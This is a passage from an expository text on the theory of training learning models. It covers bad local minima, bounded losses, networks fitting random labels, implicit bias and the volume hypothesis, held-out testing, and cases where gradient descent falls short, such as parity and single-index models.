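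The argument breaks down if someone chooses the observed entries badly. Take z = (1, 0.1, 1) and suppose every entry is observed except the product of the first and third coordinates, which is 1. The point (1, 0, −1) is then a local minimum with f ≈ 0.02, because it gets four entries wrong by 0.1 and one by 0.01. Gradient descent started nearby converges to it and predicts −1 for the missing entry. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) uses perturbations of this kind to construct n × n matrices of rank r with at least 2^(n−2r) − 1 bad local minima, not counting equivalent copies. For n = 100 and r = 1, that is about 3 · 10²⁹.

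### Classification and regression with bounded losses

A bounded loss limits the influence of outliers, but it cannot be convex. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) showed in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that such a loss can still be easy to minimise. In their classification problem, labels are 0 or 1 and the loss is (y − σ(w·x))², a smoothed version of the 0-1 loss, where σ is a smooth increasing function that rises from 0 to 1.

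They assume that an email with features x is spam with probability exactly σ(w*·x), for some unknown w* of limited length. The slope of the risk at w, in the direction pointing away from w*, is then

2 · E[ (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − w*·x) ].

Because σ is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign. If the features vary in every direction, the slope is therefore positive everywhere except at w*, so the risk rises along every ray from w* and has no other stationary point.

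Because the learner sees only the empirical risk, Mei and colleagues prove that its gradient and curvature, as well as its values, converge uniformly to those of the true risk. With m examples and d weights, the empirical and true gradients differ by at most order √(d·ln m / m) at all weight vectors simultaneously. Once m exceeds a constant times d·ln d, the empirical risk has a single local minimum. Gradient descent converges to it, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on neither d nor m.

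The same method covers linear regression with Tukey's loss, which rises with the size of the error up to a chosen threshold and is constant beyond it. If an account's storage was recorded in the wrong unit, the resulting large error then adds no more to the loss than any other error beyond the threshold. Here the noise must be symmetric, and large errors need only be less common than small ones.

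These assumptions exclude the data in the hardness proofs. Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem concerns data where a halfspace classifies 99% of the examples correctly and an adversary has placed the other 1%. In Mei and colleagues' model, the chance that an email has the less likely label depends only on w*·x, so the errors cannot pull the slope consistently in a wrong direction. Errors placed by an adversary can do this, and the product in the formula may then be negative.

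### Networks that can fit any labels

Nobody has identified comparable conditions for the data on which people train large neural networks, yet training usually succeeds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives results without explicit regularisation. All four networks also fitted the true training labels perfectly.

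| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 50.5% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy after training on random labels was about 10%, the level of chance, because the labels carried no information about the images.

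Zhang and colleagues also gave a simple way of fitting any labels exactly. They choose a direction a for which no two examples have the same value of a·x, and sort the examples by that value. The network has one hidden unit per example, where unit j outputs max(0, a·x − bⱼ) and bⱼ lies between the values of examples j − 1 and j. Only the first unit is active on the first example, so its output weight can be set to match the first label. The first two units are active on the second example, so the second output weight can then be set to match the second label, and so on. This takes 2m + d parameters for m examples, or 103,072 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the networks in the table have.

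If the network is large enough, sorting the examples and going through them once is enough to find an empirical risk minimiser. But this minimiser's output depends on an image x only through one number, its dot product a·x with a fixed vector a, so it would probably do little better than chance on new images.

### Why gradient descent reaches a perfect fit

Gradient descent benefits from having more parameters than examples, although it does not use this construction. Let rᵢ be the network's error on example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of its output on that example, and let the loss be ½·Σ rᵢ². The gradient of the loss is Σ rᵢgᵢ, which is zero at a stationary point. If the vectors g₁, …, g_m are linearly independent there, every error must be zero, so the point is a global minimum. The vectors can be independent only if the network has at least m parameters.

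Let K be the m × m matrix of products gᵢ·gⱼ, and let λ be its smallest eigenvalue. Then ‖Σ rᵢgᵢ‖² ≥ 2λL, so gradient descent with very small steps reduces the loss at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far.

The condition has to hold along the whole path. It fails, for example, when all the weights of a network with hidden layers and no constants are zero, because every gᵢ is then zero. Proofs therefore assume distinct inputs, suitable random starting weights and a very wide network, typically far wider than those in use. Each weight then moves so little during training that K hardly changes. Zhao cautions that such a theorem may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn useful features.

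### An exact convex form

Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that training a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with a penalty on the squared weights, is equivalent to a convex problem. A ReLU unit is active on an example when its output is above zero. If the set of active examples is fixed, the unit's output is linear in its weights. The convex problem therefore includes weight vectors for every possible set of active examples, with linear constraints that force each vector to be active on exactly its own set.

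The penalty also becomes convex. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights u by 2 and halving its output weight α changes no prediction. Among all such rescalings, the smallest penalty is proportional to ‖u‖·|α|, the length of the combined vector αu. Penalising the sum of these lengths works like the lasso and leaves most of the vectors at zero. The nonzero vectors are the hidden units.

The method's drawback is the number of sets. Lines can split 100 points in the plane in at most 9,902 ways, which gives about 59,000 variables if each set has one vector for positive output weights and one for negative. With 1,000 emails and 100 features, the number of sets can reach about 10¹³⁹. Froese and Hertrich note that the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of features. This doesn't contradict their NP-hardness result for two features, because the method requires a network with many hidden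 units, possibly as many as there are examples.

### What a perfect fit does to the guarantee

A network that fits its training data perfectly has no optimisation error, so the term ρ in the bound 2ε + ρ is zero. But uniform convergence requires ε to bound the generalisation gap of every network in the class. Inception trained on 50,000 examples with random labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of 90%, so ε is at least 0.9 for this class at that sample size, and the theorem that any minimiser does well gives no useful guarantee.

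Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that noisy labels cause the same problem without any randomisation experiment. If the best possible predictor errs on 5% of new cases, a predictor with no training errors has a generalisation gap of at least 5 percentage points, and no valid bound on that gap can be smaller, however much data there is.

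Uniform stability, which explains generalisation in some convex problems, does not explain it here either. A uniformly stable training procedure would have a small gap between training and test accuracy on any source of data, but this one has a gap of 90 points when the labels are random. Explicit regularisation accounts for little of the test accuracy on true labels. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%.

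The sorting construction and a trained network can both have zero training error, but one may be useless on new data while the other predicts it well. There are two competing explanations for why training finds a good minimiser.

### The optimiser's bias

One explanation is that gradient methods reach some solutions more readily than others, which is called *implicit bias*. For example, suppose a linear regression has one training example, with features (2, 1) and target 5. Every weight vector with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it, including (0, 5) and (2, 1). Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent started at zero stays on the line through zero and (2, 1) and ends at (2, 1). This is the shortest vector that fits, because any other differs from it by a vector perpendicular to (2, 1), which adds length. With more examples, each step is a combination of their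 feature vectors, and by the same argument gradient descent again finds the shortest fit.

Nobody has an equally complete account for deep networks. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that implicit bias is a key reason networks generalise, but adds that the theory is still limited.

### Typical fitting networks

The rival explanation, the *volume hypothesis*, is that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so almost any method of finding one will do. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by drawing random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only for very small training sets, where the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

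*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises an earlier argument, from Berchenko and from Buzaglo and colleagues, for why guessing could work. Suppose a fraction q of all weight settings computes the correct function. Guessing then takes at most about 1/q attempts, so it amounts to searching a finite class of about 1/q predictors. If q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly 740 examples are enough for a risk of at most 0.1, as for the class of 2¹⁰⁰ predictors discussed earlier. The number of weights matters only through q.

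Later experiments gave different results from those of Chiang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that widening a network improved the results of stochastic gradient descent but not those of random guessing. Adding layers made both worse by similar amounts. They attributed the earlier agreement between the two methods to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

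Pakman and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains part of the conflict. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1. Random guessing is impractical with hundreds of examples, so they used a random walk to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk flips a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

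| Training examples | Typical fitting network | Stochastic gradient descent | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The advantage of gradient training shrank as the data grew in most but not all of the cases tested. At 600 examples it was still between 5 and 14 points, depending on the network and data. It is unknown whether the advantage vanishes for networks with real-valued weights and millions of examples, since these experiments covered neither.

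Theoretical results are mixed too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies a simplified network that represents a low-rank matrix as a product of weight matrices and learns it from a few measurements. As the width grows, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the training data, while gradient descent is known to do well. Guessing fails because the entries of a product of two very wide random matrices are almost independent, so fitting some measurements gives almost no information about the others. As the depth grows, guessing becomes perfect, at least for the linear version with suitably normalised weights, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, which suits the task.

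The strongest theorem in favour of the volume hypothesis is from October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit the data. If a smaller network, of width w and depth k, can already compute the true function to within a small tolerance, the probability that the large one errs by more than the tolerance on a new input is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

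w·k·W·D / m.

With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and k = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the VC dimension of the large network is of the order of 100 million. The large network computes the same function as the small one if w units in each layer reproduce it and take no input from the others. This constrains only the w·W weights per layer that lead into those units, and the remaining weights can take any value. Such settings occupy far more of the weight space than those that fit the examples by accident.

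The theorem allows some wrong labels. The error is then at most of the order of W times the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the bound is informative only when fewer than about one label in W is wrong. Sampling uniformly from the networks that fit the data is infeasible in practice, so the result does not directly apply to trained networks.

It also depends on the assumption that a small network can explain the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that appeals to "simplicity" in much of the literature conceal an assumption of this kind. Classical theory proves that a simple *class* generalises, but no such theorem covers a simple *predictor*, because how simple a predictor looks depends on how one chooses to describe it. Madhow and Wang do have a theorem, but its guarantee comes from the assumption about the data, which they state openly. In general, typical minimisers need not be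 good, since every near-exact minimiser fails on Burla and Livni's convex problem.

Another popular idea is that good solutions lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports counterexamples in which solutions that occupy little volume still do well on new data.

### Testing on held-out data

Practitioners decide whether a network is good enough by measuring its error on examples not used in training, rather than by relying on these theories. The margin of about 1.4 percentage points for a spam filter tested on 10,000 fresh emails applies to a network of any size, however the learner found its weights. Inception's 85.8% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore puts its true accuracy between about 84.4% and 87.1%, with 95% confidence. The bound is tighter for very accurate predictors. A filter that makes no mistakes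 on 10,000 test emails has a risk of at most 0.03% with the same confidence.

The 1.4-point margin holds only if the test examples come from the source on which the provider will use the network and the provider does not choose the network by its test results. If the provider tests 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the union bound widens the margin to 2.3 points. If it designs each new network after seeing the previous scores, the union bound over 1,000 networks does not apply, because the networks were not all fixed before testing.

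As with the spam filter, a test does not compare a predictor with the best one in its class, even though the optimisation error here is zero. In the table of random-label results, the network with one hidden layer made no errors on the true training labels but misclassified 49.5% of the test images. Neither figure shows whether other settings of its 1.2 million weights would do much better. If somebody finds a better setting, the provider learns that the excess risk was at least the difference between the two settings' risks, but no test puts an upper limit on it.

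### Where gradient training falls short

On some problems, gradient training misses better predictors that we know exist. One example is a noiseless parity rule, where the label depends on whether the number of words present from a secret set is odd or even. With 100 words, each present with probability one half, Gaussian elimination finds the secret set from little more than 100 examples.

The gradients used in training depend on the secret set only through the average product of the label and the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. This derivative is a function of the email. For any function with an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules add up to 1, so its correlation with a typical rule is about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. The gradients are therefore almost the same whichever set is correct. Detecting a signal this weak takes around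 10³⁰ examples, and rounding errors are nearly as large as the signal. This argument applies to gradients averaged over many examples, but a specially designed network can carry out another algorithm through single-example updates. If the secret set is known to contain just three words, there are only 161,700 candidates, the correlations are around 1/400, and averages over a few hundred thousand examples can reveal them.

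*Single-index models* are a milder case, in which the target depends on one unknown direction. Suppose the d features are independent standard Gaussians and the target is t³ − 3t, where t = w*·x for a hidden vector w* of length 1. On the order of d examples are enough to determine w*. A learner uses one pass of stochastic gradient descent to train a single unit of the same form, with a weight vector w of length 1. At a random start, the overlap a = w·w* is only about 1/√d.

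The average product of the unit's output and the target is 6a³, whose slope is of order a². A step of size η therefore raises the overlap a by about ηa². The step also adds noise of length about η√d in other directions, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by about η²d·a. Progress requires η to be below about a/d, so the overlap grows by a fraction of at most a²/d per step, or 1/d² at the start, where a is about 1/√d. Escaping the starting region therefore takes about d² examples. With d = 1,000 features that is a million examples, whereas a few thousand would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved rates of this kind in 2021.

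The shortfall comes from using each example once. After two steps on the same example, the update contains the square of the target, because the first step changed the unit's output in proportion to the target. The squared target is correlated with t² − 1, for which the slope is of order a rather than a², and the same calculation then gives about d·log d examples. Lee, Oko and colleagues proved in 2024 that two-layer networks trained with reused examples learn any fixed polynomial of one direction from d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Reusing examples therefore removes most of the gap here, although a second pass can ruin the result on some convex problems.
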